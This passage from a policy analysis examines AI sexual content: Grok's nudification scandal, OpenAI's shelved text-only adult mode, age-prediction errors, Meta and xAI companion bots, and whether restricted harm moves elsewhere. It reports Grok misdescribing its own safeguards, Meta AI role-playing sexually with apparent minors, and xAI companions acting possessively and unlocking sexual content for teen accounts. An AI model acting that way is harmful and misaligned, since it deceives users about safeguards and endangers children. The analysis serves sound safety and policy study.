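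ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request the reporters gave them, so safeguards against such requests, at least blunt ones, were evidently practical in January 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that xAI had only two or three people on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. CNN also reported that three senior safety staff had left shortly before the scandal.

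Grok did refuse one request on 20 January, according to Desmarais (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, and said that xAI had blocked sexualised images of real people. A chatbot's account of its own safeguards is poor evidence, and the second round of Reuters tests, a week later, contradicted this claim.

AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted political figures, and some people who appeared to be minors. The non-profit gave no percentages and did not explain how it chose the conversations, so they may not be typical. Many may have contained only invented adults, whom spicy mode was designed to show.

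The evidence does not establish that the abuse moved from X to the app. AI Forensics and Wired had reported explicit material on Grok's website on 7 January, before the first restriction, so what researchers found there on the 19th may have been the same use continuing. The Reuters tests measured how Grok responded to requests, not how many people were making them. Detecting a move would require counts of edited images on each surface before and after 9 January, which xAI may have but has not published. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, so regulators may still be able to obtain the counts.

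### Creating an image and posting it

A request to @Grok both created an image and published it, typically under someone else's post, where the person in the image and their followers were likely to see it. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised image of herself by demanding that Grok delete it. In Grok's app, the user gets the image privately and has to take a further step to share it.

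The January restrictions did much more to stop Grok from publishing images automatically than to stop people from creating them. Limiting publication was a real benefit because, according to experts on online harassment who spoke to the Times, the episode was unique for its scale and public nature. One of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. At the rate Oh recorded, Grok posted that many sexualised images in less than a day. Someone who has to save a picture and post it from their own account also takes on more personal risk, and many people who joined in with the craze would probably not bother.

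But a private image can still be used for blackmail or passed around a school, and the person in it may not find out for months. Sexual images of children do harm even if nobody publishes them, and British law prohibits even possessing them. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, a use that the restrictions on @Grok did not address.

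The restrictions also made the problem harder to measure. In early January, anyone with access to X's posts could sample Grok's output. Once the public account stopped producing most of these images, researchers could see the drop but had no comparable way to sample images made privately. The count of public images could fall almost to zero while the total number created fell by half, stayed the same or rose.

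Grok was not the only supplier of sexualized images, even on X. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes other accounts offering to undress people in photographs. The fall in @Grok's output therefore does not mean that abuse on the platform fell by the same amount.

### Changes in March and April

In March, X added a setting that let people block Grok from editing a picture when they uploaded it. The Verge's *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos* found that the setting stopped only requests that tagged @Grok. Only the uploader could use it, so it could not help someone whose photograph a stranger had posted. Like OpenAI's opt-out for public figures, it left prevention to the people at risk. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reported that neither X nor xAI announced the setting publicly, which makes it less likely that many people used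 it.

Around 23 March, xAI limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* reports that the company gave user growth as the reason. The limit may also have reduced private abuse, since free users lost access to a tool that the January measures had left open. No before-and-after count exists to check this, and a company that restricts a feature to save money can reopen it when computing power gets cheaper.

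X was meanwhile building Grok into more of the site. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reports that on 7 April X launched a photo editor inside the box where users write posts, with a tool that lets them change a picture by describing the edit. A rule attached only to the @Grok account would not automatically cover a new tool like this, so xAI would have had to apply the rule to it separately.

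### Regulators' responses

French authorities began investigating on 2 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, the day X announced the clothing block. The sequence suggests that official pressure contributed to X's decision, though bad publicity could also explain it. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

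The law had some of the same gaps as X's restrictions. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not those a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. AI Forensics reported that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not, at that time, to Grok's own app and website. A company trying to reduce its legal exposure would have had good reason to restrict Grok's public account on X first.

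Other British rules did cover the creation of images. From 6 February, it was illegal to create or request a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, even without sharing it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also opened an investigation into X and xAI, including whether Grok's developers had built in appropriate safeguards.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, describes the case as still open, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of its investigation about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken the law. The rest of the investigation covers illegal content,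 including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It promised another update before the end of the year.

The Commission's investigation had not produced an outcome by 3 December either, in the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle argues that the Commission already has a strong case under the older Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. None of X's three reports assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the site. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts that a platform can leave an integrated chatbot out of its assessment, other companies could do the same.

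## Sexual content allowed in text only

xAI restricted Grok's sexual images after users had made millions of them. OpenAI set the limits of ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" before anyone could use it. Adults would have been able to have erotic conversations in text, but ChatGPT would not have generated explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This is an unusually clear modality restriction. OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026, so it is unknown how well the restriction would have worked.

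### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI had already loosened its rules on sexual writing in February 2025, when it changed its Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). That August, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted products that would bring quick growth but conflict with its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said the company had not yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT (O'Brien, *Dating chatbot expert*, 2025).

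On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December (404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes the post). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned his staff, and that OpenAI had introduced its advisory council on wellbeing and AI only hours before the post.

OpenAI then delayed the launch. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again to work on higher priorities, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personalised (Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026)). Later that month, in the week OpenAI announced Sora's closure, the Financial Times reported that the company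 had put adult mode on hold indefinitely.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). There were other reasons too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the damage the feature could do to OpenAI's reputation, and that employees doubted it served the company's mission. OpenAI was also dropping side projects at the time. Still, engineers had specific unsolved safety problems, so safety probably mattered more here than in the decision to close Sora.

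Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that Grok's image scandal alarmed investors. A text-only ChatGPT could not have produced such images, but the restriction seems to have reassured them less than one might expect.

OpenAI has not formally cancelled the idea of an adult mode. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual content.

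### Adult freedom and the wellbeing council

Altman mainly argued that adults should be free to use AI as they like unless they harm others. He compared erotica to R-rated films, which society keeps from children without banning them for everyone, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also reports his promise that ChatGPT would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's earlier caution over mental health made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no such problems.

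OpenAI also had a commercial motive. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. O'Brien cites an estimate by Oxford researcher Zilan Qian that about 29 million people actively use chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding.

OpenAI had already told the eight members of its council that it planned to go ahead when it briefed them in January 2026. They objected unanimously, warning that minors would find ways to access AI erotica and that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot.

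The film comparison is a good argument for letting adults decide what to read or watch, but a chatbot, unlike a film, can reply, remember a user's troubles and ask how they slept. The council's worry about dependence was mainly about users forming that kind of relationship with a chatbot, which explicit content might intensify. Altman could reply that adults are also free to enter unwise relationships with people, but that argument is weaker if the company selling the relationship can design it to be hard to leave.

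### What text-only output removes

The main benefit of a text-only limit is that it prevents ChatGPT from making realistic sexual pictures, videos or recordings of real people. In *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, Tangermann interprets the limit as an attempt to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform.

The case of Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art, suggests that it is hard to allow sexual images while keeping real people out of them. The platform permitted mature content from the start and became a hub for AI pornography, including fake images of celebrities. O'Brien reports that in 2025, under pressure from card processors and a new US law on non-consensual images, Civitai blocked deepfakes of real people, and engagement fell.

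A text-only limit also removes erotic speech, which OpenAI had already barred from GPT-4o. A phone's screen reader can still read the text aloud, but it does not whisper, laugh or respond to the user's tone.

### What it leaves

The text-only plan did not address most of the concerns that OpenAI's staff raised. According to The Decoder, employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting their real social and romantic relationships, all of which can happen in text. The month-long ChatGPT trial described earlier found no significant effect of modality on emotional dependence, so leaving out speech may not have helped much, although the trial did not study erotic conversations.

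Sexual role-play about real people would also remain possible unless OpenAI banned it separately. Someone could ask ChatGPT to play a colleague or an ex-partner, then send the result to that person as harassment. OpenAI told Nolan it would keep its rules against harmful uses such as deepfakes, but it is unclear whether those rules would cover written role-play. They would also be hard to enforce, because a written prompt usually doesn't show whether "Emma from the office" exists, whereas an uploaded photograph suggests that a request may involve a real person.

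Restricting output to text also did not solve the problem of illegal or abusive scenarios, because text can describe them too. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reports that engineers found it harder than expected to make the models produce it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and these outputs were difficult to filter out. The Decoder reports that the company struggled to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual acts and child sexual abuse.

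### The age-prediction error

OpenAI planned to rely largely on software that predicts whether a user is under 18. At one point, it mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Engadget. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, which gives:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

So up to 12 million minors a week could have passed that check. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

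Probably far fewer than 12 million minors would have received erotica. Altman said users would not get it unless they asked (PinkNews, *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss*, 2025). If one in ten of the misclassified minors had asked, 1.2 million would have received it. The error rate might also have fallen before launch, and the feature might not have been available everywhere.

However, minors who want erotica have more reason than other minors to lie about their age or borrow a parent's account, so the check might miss more than 12% of them. The total number of minors who get through could also grow if the software reassesses accounts and makes different mistakes each week.

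The Next Web reports a different error rate, about 10% of users. The two figures may be loose descriptions of the same test, but they could both be right, because one is a share of minors and the other a share of all users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in January 2026, so a 10% error rate would mean 80 million wrong predictions. If 12 million of those were minors taken for adults, the other 68 million would be adults taken for minors, or nearly 10% of all adult users.

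An adult wrongly treated as a minor can restore full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), but a minor wrongly treated as an adult has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by treating more uncertain cases as minors, but more adults would then have had to send a selfie. Requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica would have protected minors better but intruded more on adults' privacy.

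A text-only rule does not change which errors the age check makes, because the software does not use the form of ChatGPT's replies to predict age. It uses signals such as how old the account is, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they state. The rule could still reduce harm, because fewer teenagers might seek out erotic text than erotic video, and those who did would not see explicit images.

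Safeguards also have to work once a minor has been correctly identified. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content and is not supposed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. But *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found in October that the guardrails were not working as promised.

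### Sexual role-play with voices and avatars

Meta and xAI allowed sexual role-play in more modalities than OpenAI planned to.

| Product | Forms of sexual role-play | Age check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's adult mode, as planned | Text | Prediction from account and behaviour |
| Meta AI, early 2025 | Text and speech | Age on the account, which did not block role-play |
| Grok's companions, January 2026 | Text, speech and an animated avatar | Stated age in the app, none on the website |

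Meta paid celebrities, including the wrestler and actor John Cena, for the right to use their voices, and assured them that it would keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations, which showed that Meta had not done so. Using Cena's voice, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. It also did so with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

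The chatbots produced sexual conversations in celebrity voices as readily as in their other voices. A text-only rule would have protected the actors, who had licensed their voices but had not agreed to this use. Under that rule, a child could still have had much the same conversation by typing.

After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. It kept romantic role-play for adults. In later tests, Meta AI still often allowed such role-play with users who said they were underage.

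Meta called the tests "manufactured". It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to minors over 30 days, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). This suggests that sexual responses were rare, but the share of minors who received one could be higher than 0.02%. If each minor received 50 responses a month, a million responses would go to 20,000 minors. At Meta's rate, 200 of those responses would be sexual, and they could reach from a handful of the minors up to 200, or 1% of them.

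xAI's companions add an animated body. The best known is Ani, a gothic-styled character who dances on command and appears in lingerie once the user reaches "level three" (IBTimes UK). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests from November 2025 to January 2026, found that users could unlock clothing by keeping up daily "streaks". The companions also sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios, acted possessively and compared themselves with users' real friends.

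A text-only rule would remove only some of these features. A text chatbot has no outfits to unlock as rewards, but it could still count streaks, send notifications and express jealousy.

The tests also suggest that limiting minors to a safer character may not be enough. Accounts with a stated age under 18 could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, it began to reply in the adult companions' voices and gave the teenage test accounts access to sexual content. A short test before release could easily miss a fault that appears only after prolonged use.

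### Comparing erotic text, speech and images

There is a strong case for restricting images and cloned voices before text to protect the people depicted, because realism adds to the humiliation and can make a fake believable. It is much less certain that erotic speech or images harm users more than text does. OpenAI argued in the case of GPT-4o that speech may be more evocative, which is plausible but is not a measurement of harm. When OpenAI shelved adult mode, it cited a lack of hard data on how intimate conversations with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

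A study could randomly assign adult volunteers to erotic conversations in text or speech, with the same model writing the replies, and follow them for several months. It would need to measure dependence, time spent, and whether requests became more extreme. A third group could have affectionate but non-sexual conversations, to test whether the erotic content matters more than the companionship. Researchers could not ethically run such a trial on minors, the group that most worried OpenAI's critics, so the evidence about them would remain indirect.

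## Whether blocked harm moves elsewhere

When OpenAI shelved adult mode, adults who wanted an erotic conversation with an AI could still have one with Grok's companions. People who run into a restriction can often switch to another service, so whether the restriction reduces harm depends on how many of them switch and what they do there.

### A model of net harm

Let B be the harm people would do each month through one route, such as a product's image editor, if the developer left it open. The restriction blocks a share of that harm, q. Some of the blocked users find a substitute, and s is the share of blocked use that moves to it. Finally, h is the harm of the substitute relative to the original, so h = 1 means the two are equally harmful. Then:

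net harm avoided = Bq(1 − sh)

Suppose the harm B is 1,000 units and the restriction blocks 90% of it, or 900 units. If 30% of the blocked use moves to a substitute that is 80% as harmful, the substitute causes 216 units of harm and the net gain is 684. If instead 90% moves to a substitute that is 1.2 times as harmful, the substitute causes 972 units and the net gain is −72, so the restriction has increased harm.

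A restriction breaks even when sh = 1, where s is the share of blocked use that moves elsewhere and h is the harm of the substitute relative to the original. Since s cannot be more than 1, a restriction can increase total harm in this model only if the substitute is more harmful than the original. If half the blocked use moves, the substitute has to be twice as harmful to cancel the gain. The objection that users will "just go elsewhere" is usually about s, but h matters as much.

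h could be above or below 1. Someone whom Grok refuses on X may make the same picture in a private app, which is probably less harmful because the picture does not appear under the victim's own post. But someone who wanted a bikini picture may instead use a "nudifier" site, which makes people in photographs appear nude. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that many of the largest such sites can also turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts.

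The model leaves out some effects. Publicity about a ban may add harm by attracting people who had never thought of the misuse. A restriction may also reduce harm by deterring misuse in places it does not cover.

### Delay and lost legitimate use

A temporary restriction can be worthwhile even if all the misuse resumes later. If it prevents 684 units of harm a month, a six-month delay prevents 4,104 units, provided people do not make up for lost time afterwards. Delay is worth more if others use it to prepare. If banks and platforms used those six months to build defences that cut later harm by a fifth, or 200 units a month, the defences would prevent more harm than the delay itself in under two years.

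The early months of a delay are probably the most valuable, because s tends to rise as competitors catch up, as they did with live voice cloning.

The gain from a restriction also has to exceed the value of the legitimate use it prevents. Substitutes reduce that loss too, since an illustrator turned away by one image generator can try another. When many alternatives are available, a restriction therefore prevents less harm and less legitimate use.

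Disabled users may find it harder than others to replace a restricted feature. Text is a poor substitute for speech if someone cannot see the screen, and a preset voice is a poor substitute for a cloned one if someone has lost their own. Switching products can also be harder for people who need software that works with a screen reader or a switch control. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to learn a new tool, while disabled users may lose access, so a restriction can most hurt the people with the best reasons to use the feature. Exemptions for disabled users help only if they can meet the conditions.

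### Four kinds of displacement

| Where the misuse moves | Example | Likely effect on h |
|---|---|---|
| Another modality | A fraudster who cannot clone a son's voice sends a text message in his name | Lower, if realism made the original convincing |
| Another surface | A user whom @Grok refuses on X tries Grok's app | Depends on whether the new surface publishes the result |
| Another provider | A user whom ChatGPT refuses goes to a nudifier site | Often higher, because the substitute may have no safeguards |
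| Another time | A user waits for the developer to lift the restriction | About the same, unless defences have improved |

A developer can apply the same rule to every surface it runs, which xAI did not do in January 2026, and it decides when to lift the restriction. It can also use its logs to measure movement between its own surfaces. The most heated argument about displacement concerns other providers, which the developer does not control and usually has no data on.

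Harm can also move earlier in time. People who expect a ban may act before it starts, for example by downloading files they will soon lose access to.

### What makes a substitute easy to reach

To switch to an alternative, a blocked user has to know of one, be able to afford and operate it, and think it worth the trouble. Each of these requirements lowers s. In 2022, few people could run Stable Diffusion at home, so it was a substitute for relatively few of the users DALL-E 2 refused.

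Open-weight models have since become a substitute even for people who could never run one themselves, because others build services on top of them. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the nudifier sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that users of such services need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and get the first few images free.

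Other people make deepfakes even easier to produce. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole (2026)*, a map of the technologies behind these images, describes online communities that teach newcomers to make them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages with a link to a nudifier app beside the politician's biography or portrait, so visitors don't have to look for a tool or a photograph.

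Cutting off websites' payments and advertising may do little to keep blocked harm from moving to them, because site owners adapt. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research on these measures and reports that they had a limited deterrent effect. Some sites turned to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency.

### Displacement of ordinary crime

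Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer than AI companies have. They mostly ask whether measures that make a crime harder in one place, such as better locks or street lighting, just push it somewhere else.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the best-known review, examined 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks, and the opposite effect, a fall in crime somewhere the measure did not target, appeared in 27%. Where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. In the model, this means sh was usually below 1.

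The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it is not an estimate of s. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the figures are only a general guide.

The European Crime Prevention Network's review *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and offers an explanation. Much crime depends on an easy opportunity in a particular place, such as an industrial estate that empties after closing time. When the opportunity goes, many offenders give up instead of looking for another target.

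Blocking harm in one place can also reduce it in others. A burglar who hears that police are patrolling a neighbourhood may not know which streets they cover, and so may avoid them all. Similarly, users refused by one chatbot might not try others if they assumed that every chatbot had the same rules.

These findings are a good reason not to assume total displacement, but they may not carry over fully to AI. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) looked for displaced crime in areas near the targeted ones, which makes sense if offenders dislike travelling. Online, all substitutes are about equally easy to reach, and a search engine will list them. Someone who tries a second image generator also usually risks very little, unlike a burglar, who risks arrest at each new address.

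### Bans on platforms and websites

Findings on online bans are more mixed than those on burglary. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, some studies found that a ban reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed it, while others found that users migrated and stayed active, often in less visible places. These results are compatible, because a study that looks only at the original platform measures something like q and cannot measure s or h.

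In 2017, journalists discovered r/deepfakes, a Reddit community with more than 90,000 subscribers devoted to swapping celebrities' faces onto pornographic performers. Reddit banned it. The website Mr. Deepfakes launched a week later, and many members moved there. Nobody knows what share moved, because the number of Reddit subscribers can't be compared with the number of people who posted on the new site.

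FOSTA and SESTA, two American bills against sex trafficking, are a closer parallel to today's laws. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of the bills' passage in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), which found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, the number of advertisements had risen significantly, as had visits to offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

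### The end of Mr. Deepfakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later Mr. Deepfakes shut down, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites that host sexual deepfakes. They named only the anonymous forum 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

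The researchers estimated how much activity each deepfake section would have had without the bill. To do this, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average, or "synthetic control", that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the bill passed. They used it to predict the section's activity up to the end of September 2025, then compared the prediction with the actual figures.

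| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

To check whether these gaps were due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. On all three sites, the deepfake section departed most from its prediction. This is fairly strong evidence of a real change on Websites A and B. The evidence is weaker for 4chan, where only ten sections were compared, so each had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by chance. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change.

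The study is good evidence that sexual deepfakes did not decline on these sites, but much weaker evidence about how many Mr. Deepfakes users moved to them. Mr. Deepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, roughly 134 a week if users posted at a steady rate. The rise on Website A alone was more than five times that. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but displaced users can hardly account for the whole increase.

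Better AI tools may account for some of the growth in the deepfake sections. Image and video generators improved quickly in 2025, so these sections might have outgrown the rest without any closure or new law. The comparison sections contained other kinds of pornography, so they would reflect a general rise in visitors but not a rise specific to AI images.

Website A's increase began in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess their risks of illegal content, and 4chan was offline for 11 days shortly before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these events. Their conclusion that the pressure mainly moved activity around is plausible, but they did not follow individual users. Anyone who gave up when Mr. Deepfakes closed would not appear in their data.

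The 4chan results suggest that many people still wanted someone else to make sexual fakes for them. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked other users for one, most often of a private individual such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, the AI art platform that blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, also hosted tools for making them. Users uploaded small models that adapt an open image generator to depict a specific person. *Deepfakes on Demand (2025)* counted almost 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total since late 2022. The researchers analysed more than 2,000 of these models in detail and found that 96% targeted women, some of them Instagram users without many followers.

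*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation which found that about 5,000 of these 35,000 models, or about one in seven, reappeared on Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing site, after Civitai's ban. This is one of the few figures that resembles a measurement of s, but it is a poor one. People may have moved other models to sites or private channels that nobody checked, and they presumably moved the popular ones first. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, so some of the copies may not have lasted.

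The ban did not affect copies that people already had. The models had been downloaded fifteen million times, an average of over 400 each, and each copy can make an unlimited number of images on its owner's computer. Withdrawing a downloadable model mostly stops new users from finding it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off every user at once, so a later restriction can achieve more.

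### Action against nudify apps

Apple and Google have removed dozens of nudifier apps from their stores after press coverage. No before-and-after count shows how many of the apps' users moved to websites. The removals probably did some good, since the European Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach these tools. But the websites remain popular. The ten most visited received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, though one person may account for many visits.

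Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most relied on tick-boxes and pop-up warnings about consent.

The test cannot prove that the sites would do the same to a real woman's photograph, because a site could recognise an artificial face and treat it differently. That seems unlikely, but a regulator may need to rule it out, so Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

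### Whether one company's restraint achieves anything

The argument against unilateral restraint is that if many other services will produce the same voice or picture, a refusal delays an abuser by only a few minutes and deprives legitimate users of a useful feature. The refusal may even send the abuser to a company that has no moderators and is unwilling to cooperate with the police.

The argument that blocked harm moves elsewhere is stronger for determined abusers, such as organised fraudsters, than for people who misuse a tool on impulse. Suppose casual and determined users each cause 500 units of harm, the restriction blocks 90% of both, and the substitute is equally harmful. If 10% of the blocked casual use and 90% of the blocked determined use move to the substitute, the restriction avoids 450 units of harm, 405 of them from casual users. The restriction could therefore be worthwhile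 even though it barely reduces the harm from determined users.

Grok's image scandal suggests that casual misuse can be very widespread. Nudifier sites were already available in December 2025, but the number of pictures @Grok posted rose about 14-fold when users learned that they could request one with a one-line reply on X. Many of those people would probably not have registered with a nudifier site to make the same picture. X also added to the harm by showing the pictures to victims' followers, which a nudifier site does not do. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore prevent a good deal of harm by refusing such requests, even when specialist tools exist.

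This reply gets weaker as specialist tools become easier to use. When a nudifier site requires only an email address and one photograph, using it takes little more effort than using a popular chatbot, though the user still has to know about the site and be willing to visit it.

A company can also underestimate its own contribution by assuming that its competitors will never change. Suppose five companies are each responsible for 200 units of harm, and use that moves elsewhere is just as harmful. If one company blocks 90% of its share while the others stay open, and 90% of the blocked use moves to them, it avoids only 18 units. If all five do it and only 30% of the blocked use moves, to open-weight models and rogue sites, they avoid 630 units, or 126 each. The usual argument for a market-wide rule is that each company would see little benefit from acting alone, although together they would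 prevent most of the harm.

### Rules for the whole market

| Measure | What it targets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent; platforms that do not remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force; the duty on platforms began in May 2026 |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Selling, supplying or using AI systems that make such images | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
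| UK Crime and Policing Act | Making or supplying nudification tools; platforms that do not remove images within 48 hours | Law since 29 April 2026; police guidance on the tools offence published in October |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Companies that let users create nude images of real people | In effect from 1 August 2026; an appeals court temporarily blocked it in October |

The American law mainly reduces h. It makes publishing a nudified image a crime and requires platforms to take it down, but it does not ban nudifier tools, so someone refused by one company can still make the image elsewhere. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report any platform that misses the 48-hour deadline, and in May the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on the three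 sites they studied, but their data end about eight months before platforms had to comply, so their results show how people reacted to the prospect of the law rather than to its enforcement.

The European and British laws try to stop blocked harm from moving elsewhere by targeting the substitute tools themselves. The EU's rule covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that companies must also build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. This requirement extends the rule beyond specialist nudifiers to general image generators. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million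 or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

Britain had already made it a crime to create or request such an image, and the new Act extends this to supplying the tools. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the offence applies where a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for the purpose of generating intimate images. This test suits a site that advertises undressing, but it may be harder to apply to the publisher of a general open-weight model that other people turn into a nudifier. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Act also requires platforms to stop people re-uploading removed images.

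Minnesota's law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued to block it on free-speech grounds days before it took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a district judge refused to block it, largely because xAI had waited three months to sue. An appeals court then blocked the law in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but the order is temporary and the constitutional question remains open. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for nudifier apps, argues that the state drafted the law so broadly that it is plainly unconstitutional. Laws, like company policies, can prevent legitimate uses, but a law applies to every provider at once, so users cannot avoid the loss by switching.

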